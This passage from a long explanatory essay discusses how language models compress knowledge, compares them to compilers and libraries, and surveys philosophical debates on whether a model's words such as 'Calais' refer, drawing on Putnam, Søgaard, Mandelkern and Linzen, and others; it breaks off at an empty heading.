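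The area under the curve is also only a rough measure of what the weights contain. A network might need several mentions to learn the birthplace, with losses of 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1 bits and almost nothing afterwards, for an area of 26 bits. But the person's name is already in the text, so no key is necessary, and choosing among 1,024 cities takes only 10 bits. The other 16 bits come from slow learning. Finzi and colleagues compared prequential estimates with a stricter method, which trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the difference between their predictions. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger, though the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

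Until recently, even the idea that a prequential code contains the model was only a plausible interpretation, because Alice sends only labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved it under certain conditions in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They consider all the weights that the same training procedure could have produced from the same pictures with other labels. On average, the prequential length minus the final loss is at least the number of bits needed to pick out the actual weights from that set. If training involves chance, the relevant quantity is how much information the weights carry about the labels.

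The proof requires a network that fits its training labels nearly perfectly without simply memorising them. In a test on 99 networks, three that had learned very little gave a negative amount of information. The proof may not apply to language models, since no model can predict every word that people write. Yang and colleagues leave transformers, language data and large-scale training to future work.

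### Computing instead of storing

Kolmogorov complexity measures how long a program is, not how long it runs. This leaves a gap in the argument, because an interpreter can sometimes compute the missing bits instead of storing them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess from only the rules and a fairly short learning procedure. Its trained weights have low complexity because the rules and the procedure are enough to reproduce them. But a computer that starts with only these would need thousands of hours on specialised processors to reproduce the weights, and until then it could not play nearly as well.

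To take account of this, Finzi and colleagues introduce a measure called epiplexity. It uses the two-part code, but considers only programs P that run within a time limit T. For random data X, they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average cost of encoding the data with it. The length of P* is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can find in the data. The average cost that remains is the time-bounded entropy, which this observer cannot tell from chance. The output of a good random-number generator has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program and a short seed produce it. To an observer without the time to find the seed, it has hardly any structure and nearly the maximum entropy.

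Their experiments with cellular automata show how much can depend on computing time. In one, they took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, applied a fixed rule 48 times and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. All the rules were about equally short. The networks quickly learned nearly everything there was to learn with rule 15, but made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly for as long as training continued.

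Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide. Networks that had to predict the final row directly held more and more structure as their computing budget grew, probably because they were learning how these patterns behave. Other networks could write out the intermediate rows. Above a certain budget, they suddenly did better with much less structure, probably because they had learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly. So an interpreter with little computing time may need to contain more knowledge than one with plenty. A language model has a fixed amount of computation for each token, so stored knowledge is more useful to it than Kolmogorov complexity would suggest.

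Finzi and colleagues also compared ordinary web text with chess games and small pictures. The text had the highest epiplexity and the pictures the lowest, and over 99% of the information in the pictures was unpredictable. Even in the text, structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information. In terms of the birthplace example, most of what people write does not recur often or regularly enough to be worth moving into a model. High epiplexity does not guarantee that a model will do well at a particular task, because it measures the amount of structure and not what the structure is about.

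### Where the message ends

A bit count also depends on where the message ends and the interpreter begins. If the message is Anna's sentence, everything else belongs to the interpreter, including the weights, the software that runs them and any documents the application can search. The argument places the missing knowledge somewhere in the interpreter but cannot identify which part holds it, because the invariance theorem has a single constant c for the whole interpreter. A small model that looked up Calais in a gazetteer would satisfy the theorem just as well as a large one that had learned the geography of France.

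In a prequential code for a language model's training, the message is the entire training text, and the interpreter is an untrained network with a program for training it. The message therefore contains nearly all the information about Calais that the network will ever have.

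## The comparison with a compiler

Counting bits shows that an interpreter must supply whatever a short text leaves out, but not how the interpreter does this. *Language Ex Machina* compares the process to compiling, in which a program called a compiler translates the code people write into elementary operations that a processor can carry out. The comparison is useful because engineers know exactly how a compiler works.

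### One line of code

Suppose a programmer has a year of daily temperatures and wants them in order. In a language like C, the program might include this line:

`sort(temperatures, 365);`

The line contains no instructions for sorting. A compiler and a companion program called a linker make it runnable in six stages.

1. The compiler splits the line into seven tokens: "sort", an opening bracket, "temperatures", a comma, "365", a closing bracket and a semicolon.
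2. It arranges the tokens in a parse tree. At the top is a call to a routine, and below it are the routine's name and the two items that the routine will work on. If the programmer had left out a bracket, the compiler would stop here with an error.
3. It looks up both names in a symbol table, a list of every name in the program and what the name stands for. An earlier line has declared "temperatures" as a row of 365 numbers, and another has declared "sort" as a routine that needs a row of numbers and a count. A misspelt name would have no entry and cause an error.
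4. It writes intermediate code, a series of simple steps that would suit any processor: pass on the address of the row, pass on the number 365, call "sort".
5. It converts these steps into machine code for one type of processor. The address of the sorting routine stays blank, because the routine is not in this program.
6. The linker finds the routine in a library, which is a collection of ready-made routines, and fills in the address.

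When the program runs, the processor makes roughly 3,000 comparisons between temperatures. The programmer typed 24 characters.

### What corresponds in a language model

A language model also starts with tokens, but its token list is based on how often fragments occur in text, not on grammar. It has no separate parse tree. Its activations contain some information about grammar, mixed with everything else the network is computing.

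The symbol table is the closest counterpart to an internal mapping, and its entries come from two places. The program itself declares "temperatures", while "sort" comes from a library that existed before the program. In the sentence about the last ferry to Dover, "Anna" is like "temperatures" because the text introduces her, and "Calais" is like "sort". The weights correspond to the library, and the activations in the middle layers are something like intermediate code, though nobody designed its notation.

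A programming language has rules that determine which entry a name refers to at each point in a program, but English does not. "Dover" could be the English port or the capital of Delaware, and a model has to use context, here the mentions of the ferry and Calais, to make one of them more probable. The model's output is also probabilistic, so it can continue the same prompt differently each time, whereas the sorting routine should put the same temperatures in the same order on every run.

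The lack of a written specification is a bigger difference, because it means there is no exact standard for a model's mistakes. Parikh, in *Language as Social Software*, explains what the standard is for a compiler. Suppose a program α is meant to compute a function f. A processor handles only codes for numbers, so let m(n) be the code for the number n, and let C(α) be the compiled program. The compiled program is correct if, for every n,

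C(α)(m(n)) = m(f(n))

In other words, running it on the code for n gives the code for the right answer. People can sometimes prove this for a whole language. *Provably Correct Compiler Generation* (1992), a thesis from Aarhus University, describes a program that turns written definitions of programming languages into compilers, and proves that program correct. One of the resulting compilers handled a sizeable part of Ada. Nobody has written such a definition of English. A model's training text contains examples of what people wrote, not a definition of what the model should compute.

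### Compiling and interpreting

Stage 5 has no counterpart in a language model, which doesn't translate a prompt into a separate program that could run without the model. In this respect a language model is closer to an interpreter, which carries out a program's instructions as it reads them and so is needed every time the program runs. Many systems both compile and interpret. The standard version of Python, for example, first compiles a program into intermediate code and then interprets that code.

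Training looks more like compiling, since it turns a large body of text into a separate program, the network, that can run without the text. But a compiled program should do what its source code specifies, and training text, such as a guidebook to Calais, doesn't specify what the network should do.

### What a library saves

A library saves bits in the same way as a model that stores a birthplace once. Suppose 50 programs use a sorting routine that takes 2,000 bits. If each program contains its own copy, the total is 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 bits. A library stores the routine once, and each program contains only a call to it. A 10-bit call can identify one of 1,024 routines, so the total is 2,000 + 50 × 10 = 2,500 bits, a fortieth as much.

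The library corresponds to the constant in the invariance theorem. Anyone who receives one of the programs without the library has only the 10-bit call, and the call's meaning depends on which library is installed. If someone replaces the routine with one that sorts from highest to lowest, all 50 programs behave differently, even though nobody has edited them.

### A variable with no thermometer

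If the programmer had called the row of numbers "prices" or "x7" instead of "temperatures", the compiler would normally have produced the same machine code, because it uses the name only to find the entry in the symbol table. The line would compile whether the numbers came from a thermometer, a stock exchange or a random-number generator.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this feature of compilers in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978) to argue against procedural semantics, the view that the meaning of a sentence is a procedure. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had proposed a version in which a listener compiles a sentence into mental instructions and can then execute them. Fodor objected that compiling only translates one code into another. A theory of meaning should explain what connects "Is the soup hot?" to the soup, and a translation into machine code does not explain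 that, because machine instructions are about memory addresses.

Compiler writers do use the word "semantic". Feldman and Gries, in *Translator Writing Systems*, apply it to everything a translator does after dealing with syntax. In the temperature example, this would include checking that "temperatures" is a row of numbers, but such checks don't involve the weather.

Parikh has an example in which the machine code doesn't even determine which numbers a program is about. A program sets x to 2 and y to 3 and multiplies them. Inside the computer, a string of n copies of the letter "a" represents the number n, so the compiled program takes "aa" and "aaa" and produces "aaaaaa". But if someone instead uses "a" for zero, "aa" for one and so on, the same compiled program takes 1 and 2 and produces 5. It then computes the function (m + 1) × (n + 1) − 1 rather than multiplication. Rapaport (2015),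 in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, surveys the positions in the philosophy of computing on whether a program is about anything outside the computer.

Parikh also applies the idea to English, with an example in which Jane has no potatoes, John gives her five, and then he asks for three back. A program that answers "two potatoes" is right. It would also be right in an invented language in which "potato" means tomato and "tomato" means potato, so it could answer correctly without being able to tell the two languages apart. This swap becomes harder to maintain as the amount of text grows. Cookbooks and gardening guides mention that ripe tomatoes are usually red and that potatoes grow underground. One would have to reinterpret "red" and "underground" to keep those sentences true, and then the words that occur with them. Parikh thinks an English speaker differs from the program in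 being able to go to a grocer, ask for potatoes and refuse tomatoes.

Johnson-Laird replied to Fodor in the same volume of the journal *Cognition* with *What's Wrong with Grandma's Guide to Procedural Semantics*, and Fodor answered briefly in *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979). According to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Johnson-Laird accused Fodor of making up a straw man and demolishing it. Dennett, a long-standing opponent of Fodor, thought Johnson-Laird had defended this charge well. He also complained that Fodor argued from general principles and took little interest in how the programs he criticised worked.

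The charge is partly fair, because a procedure doesn't have to end inside the computer. A listener's procedure for "Is the soup hot?" could include tasting the soup, and the program in a thermostat does read a thermometer. But the connection to the world comes from the tongue or the sensor, and compiling adds nothing to it. So Fodor was right about compilers, even if procedural semantics can survive his objection as a theory of people. The defence doesn't apply to a model trained only on text, because it has no senses or sensors.

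The gap also arises for human thought. Fodor believed that thinking consists of computations on sentences in an inner language, and these sentences also need a connection to what they are about. Dennett quotes him conceding in 1985 that nobody had an adequate account of that connection.

The comparison with a compiler also understates how much names affect a language model. Renaming a variable doesn't change the machine code, but replacing "temperature" with "price" in "The temperature in Calais fell to" changes the model's predictions for the next tokens. Euros should become more likely than degrees, and larger numbers more plausible. The network therefore holds information about temperature that it links to the word, while a compiler holds none. This information could still be only correlations between words, and it doesn't let the network measure temperature, but the claim about an internal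 mapping is a claim about this information. Fodor's objection doesn't count against that claim, only against the further step from a mapping to reference.

### Learning a language from source code

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about whether a system could learn a programming language from a vast amount of source code, with no examples of that code running. To count as understanding the language, the system must be able to do everything a compiler does. Bender and Koller argued that this would be difficult and perhaps impossible, because source code alone carries no information about how to turn it into results.

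One reply is that real code does contain some evidence of what it means. Programmers write tests with assertions, which state that two expressions have the same value. A file might contain "assert sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]". Programmers usually write assertions they expect to pass, so a reader could begin to work out what "sort" does. In 2021, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* whether assertions could ever be enough to learn meaning, even for an ideal learner with unlimited data.

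They give the learner more than any collection of code would. It can choose any two expressions e and e′ and any context κ, meaning the code before and after the expression, and ask whether e and e′ have the same value there. It always gets a true answer. The learner, which they call μ, uses these questions to build a representation of each expression. A second program, δ, then receives two representations and a context and has to decide whether the expressions are equal in value. It can't ask questions of its own. The learner has emulated the meaning of the language if δ is always right:

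value of e in κ = value of e′ in κ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers yes

The same μ and δ must work for every language in a given class, because the learner isn't told in advance which of them it is reading.

Emulation is possible if the languages are strongly transparent, which means that each expression has the same value in every context where it occurs. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2 + 6" is 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and returns the position of the first that does. If the order starts with the shortest strings, both "2 + 6" and "5 + 3" return the position of "8", so δ only has to compare two positions. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself. A modified version of the proof covers other relations, such as entailment, but the representations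 then grow exponentially with the length of the expression instead of linearly.

This success is limited because, as with the entailments between sentences about cats, the learner could get every group of equal expressions right without connecting any of them to a quantity.

### The hidden number

Variables break strong transparency because the same expression can have different values, as when "x + 6" is 8 after "x = 2" and 9 after "x = 3". To show that this can make emulation impossible, Merrill and colleagues construct a class of languages, each of which is Python with an extra symbol, M. In each language M has a fixed value m, which can be any whole number or infinity, and the learner isn't told what it is. The programs define a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n, written out in the program, is less than M. The learner has to represent leq() and True well enough for δ to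 decide, for every n, whether they are equal.

Suppose M is infinite, so that the answer to every question about leq() and True is yes. The learner has to stop asking at some point, say when the largest n it has tried is 1,000. If m had been 1,001, it would have received the same answers and built the same representations. But in a program where n is 5,000, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if m is 1,001. Since δ has the same information in both cases, it gives the same answer, which must be wrong in one of them. If the learner asks more questions, the same problem arises with larger numbers.

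None of these languages is difficult for someone who knows m, which Merrill and colleagues compare to a cryptographic key. The result also depends on allowing m to be infinite. If m had to be finite, the learner could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer changed. And if no program could contain a number above a million, about 20 questions would be enough, because each question could halve the remaining range.

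### How far the proof applies to ordinary text

Merrill and colleagues expect the meaning of natural language to be harder, if anything, to learn from text, though they do not claim to have proved anything about it. Expressions such as "she", "here" and "the last ferry" often refer to different things. In the proof, the surrounding code is enough to determine a value, but the referent of "that" may depend on what the speaker was pointing at.

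Ordinary text is also a much worse source of answers than the one in the proof. Sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" work like assertions, but a model can't request them, and people sometimes lie or get things wrong. Merrill and colleagues examine one such complication, disagreement between writers. Both results carry over if all the text comes from one author, who asserts only what holds in every situation they consider possible. The situation changes if many authors contribute and the learner finds out only whether at least one of them would treat two sentences as equivalent. Suppose one author thinks both sentences are false. A second author may agree, or may think that only the second sentence is true. The learner gets a yes in both cases because of the first author. But in the second case the sentences differ, since somebody believes one and nobody believes the other.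 Even with unlimited questions, the learner couldn't tell which case it was in.

In other ways, the proof's standard is too strict. A learner fails if it makes a single mistake, even about a number with more digits than anyone will ever write, and people would fail by that standard too. Parikh discusses a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, about an operation called "quus". Quus gives the sum of two numbers if both are below some limit, say 750, and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only seen sums of numbers below the limit cannot prove that "plus" doesn't mean quus, yet children learn addition from a limited number of sums.

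A learner that prefers short descriptions would choose addition, because specifying the limit takes extra bits. For the same reason, after a thousand positive answers it would probably guess that M is infinite. It might be wrong, but it would still interpret the language correctly for every n it was likely to meet. Being correct only for likely values of n doesn't count as emulation under the definition, and Merrill and colleagues leave a version that tolerates errors or uses probabilities to future work.

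The proof shows that even a large number of assertions will not always settle what a text means. It does not show that a network trained on ordinary code or prose will fail in practice. Experiments on models trained on programs address that question more directly. Real code also comes with comments, manuals and error messages, which the proof does not consider.

### A compiler inside the prompt

So far the compiler or library has stood for the network, but in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Cleo Nardo puts the compiler in the prompt. Once computer memories were large enough, programmers could keep compilers in them permanently. Nardo predicted that prompt writers would do something similar as models became able to take in longer texts, and sketched a "high-level prompting language" called EigenFlux.

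An EigenFlux prompt has two parts. One, which Nardo calls the compiler-prompt, is a novel-length text that introduces characters called Alice1, Alice2 and so on, each with a detailed personality and set of skills. The other is a shorter piece of prose in which some of these characters work on the user's problem. Its writer could mention Alice1 without knowing how the compiler-prompt describes her, much as a programmer can call "sort" without having read the sorting routine. Nardo hoped that people would test each character thoroughly, combine the reliable ones into groups, and treat each group as a single unit in a still higher-level language.

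The long text is more like a library than a compiler, because it doesn't translate anything. In the comments, Nardo also calls it a "library prompt" and compares it to the line of Python that loads a package of mathematical routines. One reader objected that every new model would need its own version, just as every type of processor needs its own compiler, and that the randomness of the output would make such programs unreliable.

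The overhead also differs from that of an ordinary library. The name "Alice1" saves the writer from describing her again, but the description has to be in the prompt whenever the model uses it, so it counts as part of the message. The description is also incomplete. One of Nardo's suggested characters is a ruthless bond trader, and these words are useful only to a model that already has some information about bond traders.

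## Whether an internal mapping amounts to reference

A detailed map of the Channel coast in a model's activations would be an internal mapping, but like the symbols in Fodor's compiler, it might have no connection to the coast itself. Some philosophers think nothing inside a language model could make its word "Calais" refer to the town. Others think the word does refer, and several of them think the map plays little or no part in making it refer.

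### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his main example, in which a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. It can look up any word, but each definition only leads to more words to look up.

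Harnad was criticizing programs that apply written rules to symbols, and he expected neural networks to help. A network could link the symbol "dog" to images of dogs and to the features that distinguish dogs from other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this leaves the problem unsolved, because a link from a word to a stored image only connects one representation to another, and something still has to make the image about dogs. They argue that language models have the same problem as the programs Harnad criticized, with vectors in place of symbols.

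In Bender and Koller's octopus test, from 2020, two English speakers on neighbouring desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would eventually fail, for example by not knowing what to say when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. This prediction has held up poorly, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. In their version of the story, the castaways might never notice the change.

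As *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) describes the test, the octopus also could not pick out a coconut if it suddenly had to, however well it can chat. Knowing that "coconut" often occurs near "brown" and "hairy" would not help, because it learned those words in the same way.

### Relabelling three towns

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this worry precise in 1981. He argued that knowing which sentences of a language are true is not enough to work out what its words refer to. An example world with only three towns shows why.

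| Expression | Usual interpretation | Relabelled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | Calais | Dover |
| "Dover" | Dover | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Calais |
| "is a port" | true of Calais and Dover | true of Dover and Paris |
| "is in France" | true of Calais and Paris | true of Dover and Calais |
| "is across the water from" | links Calais and Dover | links Dover and Paris |

The relabelled interpretation shifts every name to the next town and shifts the predicates to match. "Calais is a port" stays true, because "Calais" now refers to Dover and "is a port" is still true of Dover. "Dover is in France" stays false, because "Dover" now refers to Paris and "is in France" is no longer true of Paris. Sentences without names also keep their truth values. "Some town in France is not a port" is normally true because of Paris, and after relabelling it is true because of Calais.

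In general, let π be any rule that reassigns the objects among themselves, one to one. If a name used to refer to x, let it now refer to π(x), and let each predicate be true of π(x) exactly when it used to be true of x. Then every sentence is true under the new interpretation if and only if it was true under the old one. There are 3! = 6 such interpretations for three towns, including the usual one, and 1,000!, or about 10^2,567, for a thousand towns.

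Parikh's swap of "potato" and "tomato" created conflicts with words such as "red", and more text made the conflicts worse. Putnam's method adjusts all the words together, so more text creates no such conflicts.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) applies a similar idea to training. Suppose the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, which has English syntax but wildly different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, a model would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. But what people write depends on how things are. If "Calais is in France" were false in English*, few people would write it, and the training text would be different. The argument therefore works best for interpretations like the one in the table, which keep true sentences true.

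The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related problem about structure in 1928. Suppose three states in a network have the same structure as the three towns, in that some relation holds between one pair and not between the others. Any three objects have this structure under some relation. Given three spoons, one can define a relation that holds between two of them but not between either one and the third. So if any relation is allowed, a match in structure shows hardly anything except that there are enough objects.

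Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that researchers who study neural networks do not get to choose the relation. They compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the relation between the towns must also be distance. Calais is roughly 40 kilometres from Dover and 235 from Paris, and Dover is roughly 265 from Paris. These distances all differ, so at most one of the six ways of pairing three vectors with the towns can match them, and possibly none will.

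A match would then be evidence that the network had learned some geography. But it would not single out the towns themselves, because a scale model of them would match equally well. It also would not explain why the relation that counts is distance rather than whatever "distance" would stand for after relabelling.

### Five positions

Søgaard sorts the published views on language models into five positions. The last column of this table adds what each implies about an internal mapping.

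| Position | What a model's words have | Role of an internal mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no meaning | not sufficient for reference |
| Inference only | meaning through links to other words, but no reference | not sufficient for reference |
| Structure | reference, because the model's states match the structure of the world | necessary and, at least in principle, sufficient |
| History | reference, because of how people have used the words | irrelevant |
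| Chatbots only | reference, but only after training with human feedback | not sufficient |

Søgaard thinks that people who say models have only syntax mostly agree with those who say models have only inference. A model can infer that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle, even in sentences that were not in its training text. Models are too small to have memorised all such inferences, so anyone who still calls this syntax is mainly disagreeing about what "syntax" means.

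Søgaard favours a sixth position, in which models' words get their reference from both structure and history. A colour word might refer mainly because of its place among other colour words, while a proper name might refer mainly because of its history. In that case, an internal mapping would matter a great deal for "orange" and much less for "Calais".

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill reject an assumption behind the octopus test, that a word gets its meaning from its referent. "Justice" has no obvious referent and "perpetual motion machine" has no possible one, but both mean something. Even for "postage stamp", it is hard to say what the referents have in common. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. On their view, something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the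 letter delivered. This is its conceptual role, or its place among concepts such as payment and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, nobody had to learn separately that credit cards could buy stamps.

On this view, an internal mapping provides much of what meaning requires. Whether "stamp" means anything to a model depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another, and nobody can tell that from its design or training data alone. A model might be able to learn these relations from text alone. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the mathematical result that a record of one quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a changing system with many quantities. Their octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what coconuts look like. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role.

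The main difficulty for this account is that relabelling leaves every word in the table with the same relations to all the other words, so conceptual role alone cannot determine whether "Calais" is about Calais or Dover. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and that something outside them has to pick out the ones that fit the actual world. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that meaning doesn't require this, but then their account would explain how a model can reason about ports without explaining how it could be talking about a particular one.

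The problem might not arise for a word like "and", since it doesn't refer to anything and a few rules seem to give its whole meaning. Two sentences together let one infer the sentence that joins them with "and", and the joined sentence lets one infer each part. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model could get the whole meaning of "and" from rules like these.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree. They point out that an electronic AND gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, and conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only when it joins things that can be true or false. They deny that a model's sentences can be true or false, but this denial relies on their separate argument that models lack the necessary intentions. The AND gate is therefore not independent evidence that a model's "and" is meaningless.

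### Structure that a model uses

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed that a match in structure is not enough, and that the system must also use the match, which must help explain why the system succeeds. This excludes the spoons, because nothing uses their resemblance to the towns. Søgaard argues that language models meet the condition. They rely on the distances and directions between vectors to draw inferences, and in several studies, models with a closer match to other languages or to knowledge bases performed better.

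Some of Søgaard's main evidence comes from translation. Researchers can align the word vectors of two languages without starting from any translated words, and then use the alignment as a bilingual dictionary. According to Søgaard, this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words.

That conclusion is too strong, because the dictionary links words only to other words. Relabelling both languages in the same way would leave the dictionary unchanged. Matches between text models and image models have a similar limit, since images are also representations. Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak reference (to some representation of the world) from strong reference (to the world itself) and claiming evidence only for weak reference.

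The philosopher Frances Egan has pointed out a problem with Shea's condition. Many correlations could help explain a system's success, and choosing among them seems to depend on which explanation people find simplest. It would be odd if what a state refers to depended on that.

### A word's history of use

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with someone who refers to a man he knows almost nothing about. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and he texts this to a friend. The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the same sentence, the trail would not be about anyone.

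Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history. Luke's word goes back to Peano through the page he read and generations of other people, while the ants' trail has no such link to him. This explanation comes from externalism, which Putnam and Kripke developed in the 1970s. In one of Putnam's examples, a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech points to an elm and calls it a beech. This is false, so the person's word "beech" must still refer to beeches.

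People also used the words in a model's training text to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's own words to refer. The history also provides a reply to the relabelling argument, which is based only on sentences and their truth values. The relabelled interpretation links "Calais" to Dover, but no chain of use connects the two. An internal mapping plays almost no part in this account. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may, at most, need to draw some ordinary inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, and they see no reason why a model could not do that.

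They do not claim to have shown that models' words refer. They leave open whether a model can belong to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, as Luke does. To make it more plausible that a model can, they describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, but learns to chat on it fairly normally. Most people would presumably say that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, and people may be assuming that he has intentions that a program would lack.

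Søgaard thinks this kind of account is too generous. Suppose two models train on the sentence "Benny slams the door", starting from different random weights. One learns to predict "door" from "slams", and the other from "Benny". Their words have the same history, but the model that relies on "slams" seems to understand more. Even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have words with the right history. These examples show that history is not enough for understanding. They are weaker objections to Mandelkern and Linzen, who ask only whether the words refer and whose own example is about someone who understands very little.

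Giosue Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen in 2024 by defending internalism, the view that meaning depends on what is inside a speaker's mind. According to Søgaard, they seem to accept the historical account for certain parts of speech but reject it as a general explanation of reference. They conclude that language models have only inferential meaning.

### What training selects for

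Coelho Mollo and Millière's account applies to a model's internal states as well as its words. They first separate reference from other things that researchers call grounding, such as linking a word to sensory images, other words or database entries, or establishing that two speakers mean the same thing by it. Each of these connects one representation to another, which is not enough to connect a word to the world.

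According to the theories they draw on, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so, because evolution or learning selected it for this. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, so smoke without fire is not a mistake. Evolution did select some neurons in the brain to respond to edges in what a person sees, so if one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

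Language models can meet the information condition through people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because what they have read or heard goes back to people who have. Training text connects a model to uranium in the same way.

The function condition is harder to meet. Ordinary training selects a model for predicting the next token, and a wrong prediction is a mistake about a text. But developers often train chatbots further with human feedback. People rank the model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and the training makes answers like the highly ranked ones more likely. If such a model outputs "Calais is in Belgium", it has failed at something that training selected it for. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the answer misrepresents Calais, and so refers to it.

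On this account, reference requires some internal mapping, because the model needs states that carry information about Calais. A map with the right structure can help, but it isn't enough without the right kind of training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument more tentatively to models trained without human feedback. A prompt with examples of colour names and their numerical codes sets a standard of accuracy for the model's next answer. A model that trains on records of a board game may have to learn the rules to predict the moves. Søgaard's label "chatbots only" is therefore a little too narrow for their view.

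Their account implies, surprisingly, that images and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match images with their captions. It links "dog" to pictures of dogs, much as Harnad recommended, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing in its training that would give it the function of representing the world correctly. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures do not change the model. A chatbot trained only on text, however, can meet both conditions.

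This may be unfair to CLIP. A caption usually fits a photograph because it describes what was in front of the camera, so training a model to match them also rewards a kind of accuracy. Human rankings do not directly test the facts either, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all make the same mistake, training selects for it, which suggests that the function of the training is to produce answers people approve of. Rewarding a model for writing programs that pass their tests would avoid this problem, but it would not connect the model to Calais.

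Søgaard has a different objection. Suppose a model is already so good that training with feedback leaves its weights unchanged. The files from before and after training are then identical, yet only one of them refers to anything. If people copy both files, and then copy the copies, whether each copy refers depends on which file it came from. Søgaard finds this absurd, but anyone who explains reference by history has to accept that identical things can differ in this way, just as a real banknote differs from a perfect forgery.

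### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, test the view that models are a cultural technology, meaning that they pass on what people have written, as a library does, and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. On this view, a model's words can have only derivative meaning, just as a photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did. The test uses names that nobody has used for a particular thing before, because past use cannot explain how such a name refers to that thing.

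Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can have derivative meaning too. A simple program could take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is new and false, but it means something, because its words come from people and the program has preserved the form of a meaningful sentence. A program that drew single words at random could produce the same sentence only by a fluke, and they would not count it as a meaningful sentence. Language models produce intelligible text when they train on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if they trained on gibberish. This makes them more like the program that replaces names.

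Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, belonged to the circle around the Committee of Public Safety and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably nobody had used it for him before. In another task, a model would draw a picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, which would not have existed before the model drew them.

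Lederman and Mahowald doubt that such a name gets its reference from any of the people involved, whether they gave feedback on the model, built it, wrote the prompt or read the answer. Models trained without human feedback could probably do the task well enough too. If a random process happened to produce the prompt, no user's intentions could settle what the name meant. Readers are the most promising source, but they can also find meaning in marks that the wind has left in sand.

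A simpler explanation would be that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, which Dennett and others have defended, a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, for anyone who thinks this view might be right, novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

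The evidence so far is thin, because it mostly rests on the assumption that models can do these tasks, without measurements of how reliably they do them. The Marion Starlight example is not a clear success. The answer mentions a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, which sounds more like the work of Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the committee and died with him. If the description alone determines whom the name refers to, it is uncertain who that is.

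The case that the new name refers to Robespierre would be much stronger if the model linked it to the same internal state as "Robespierre", which researchers could investigate by looking inside the model. A name the model has invented may therefore need an internal mapping to refer to anything, even if such a mapping is irrelevant for a name with a long history.

### Missing intentions

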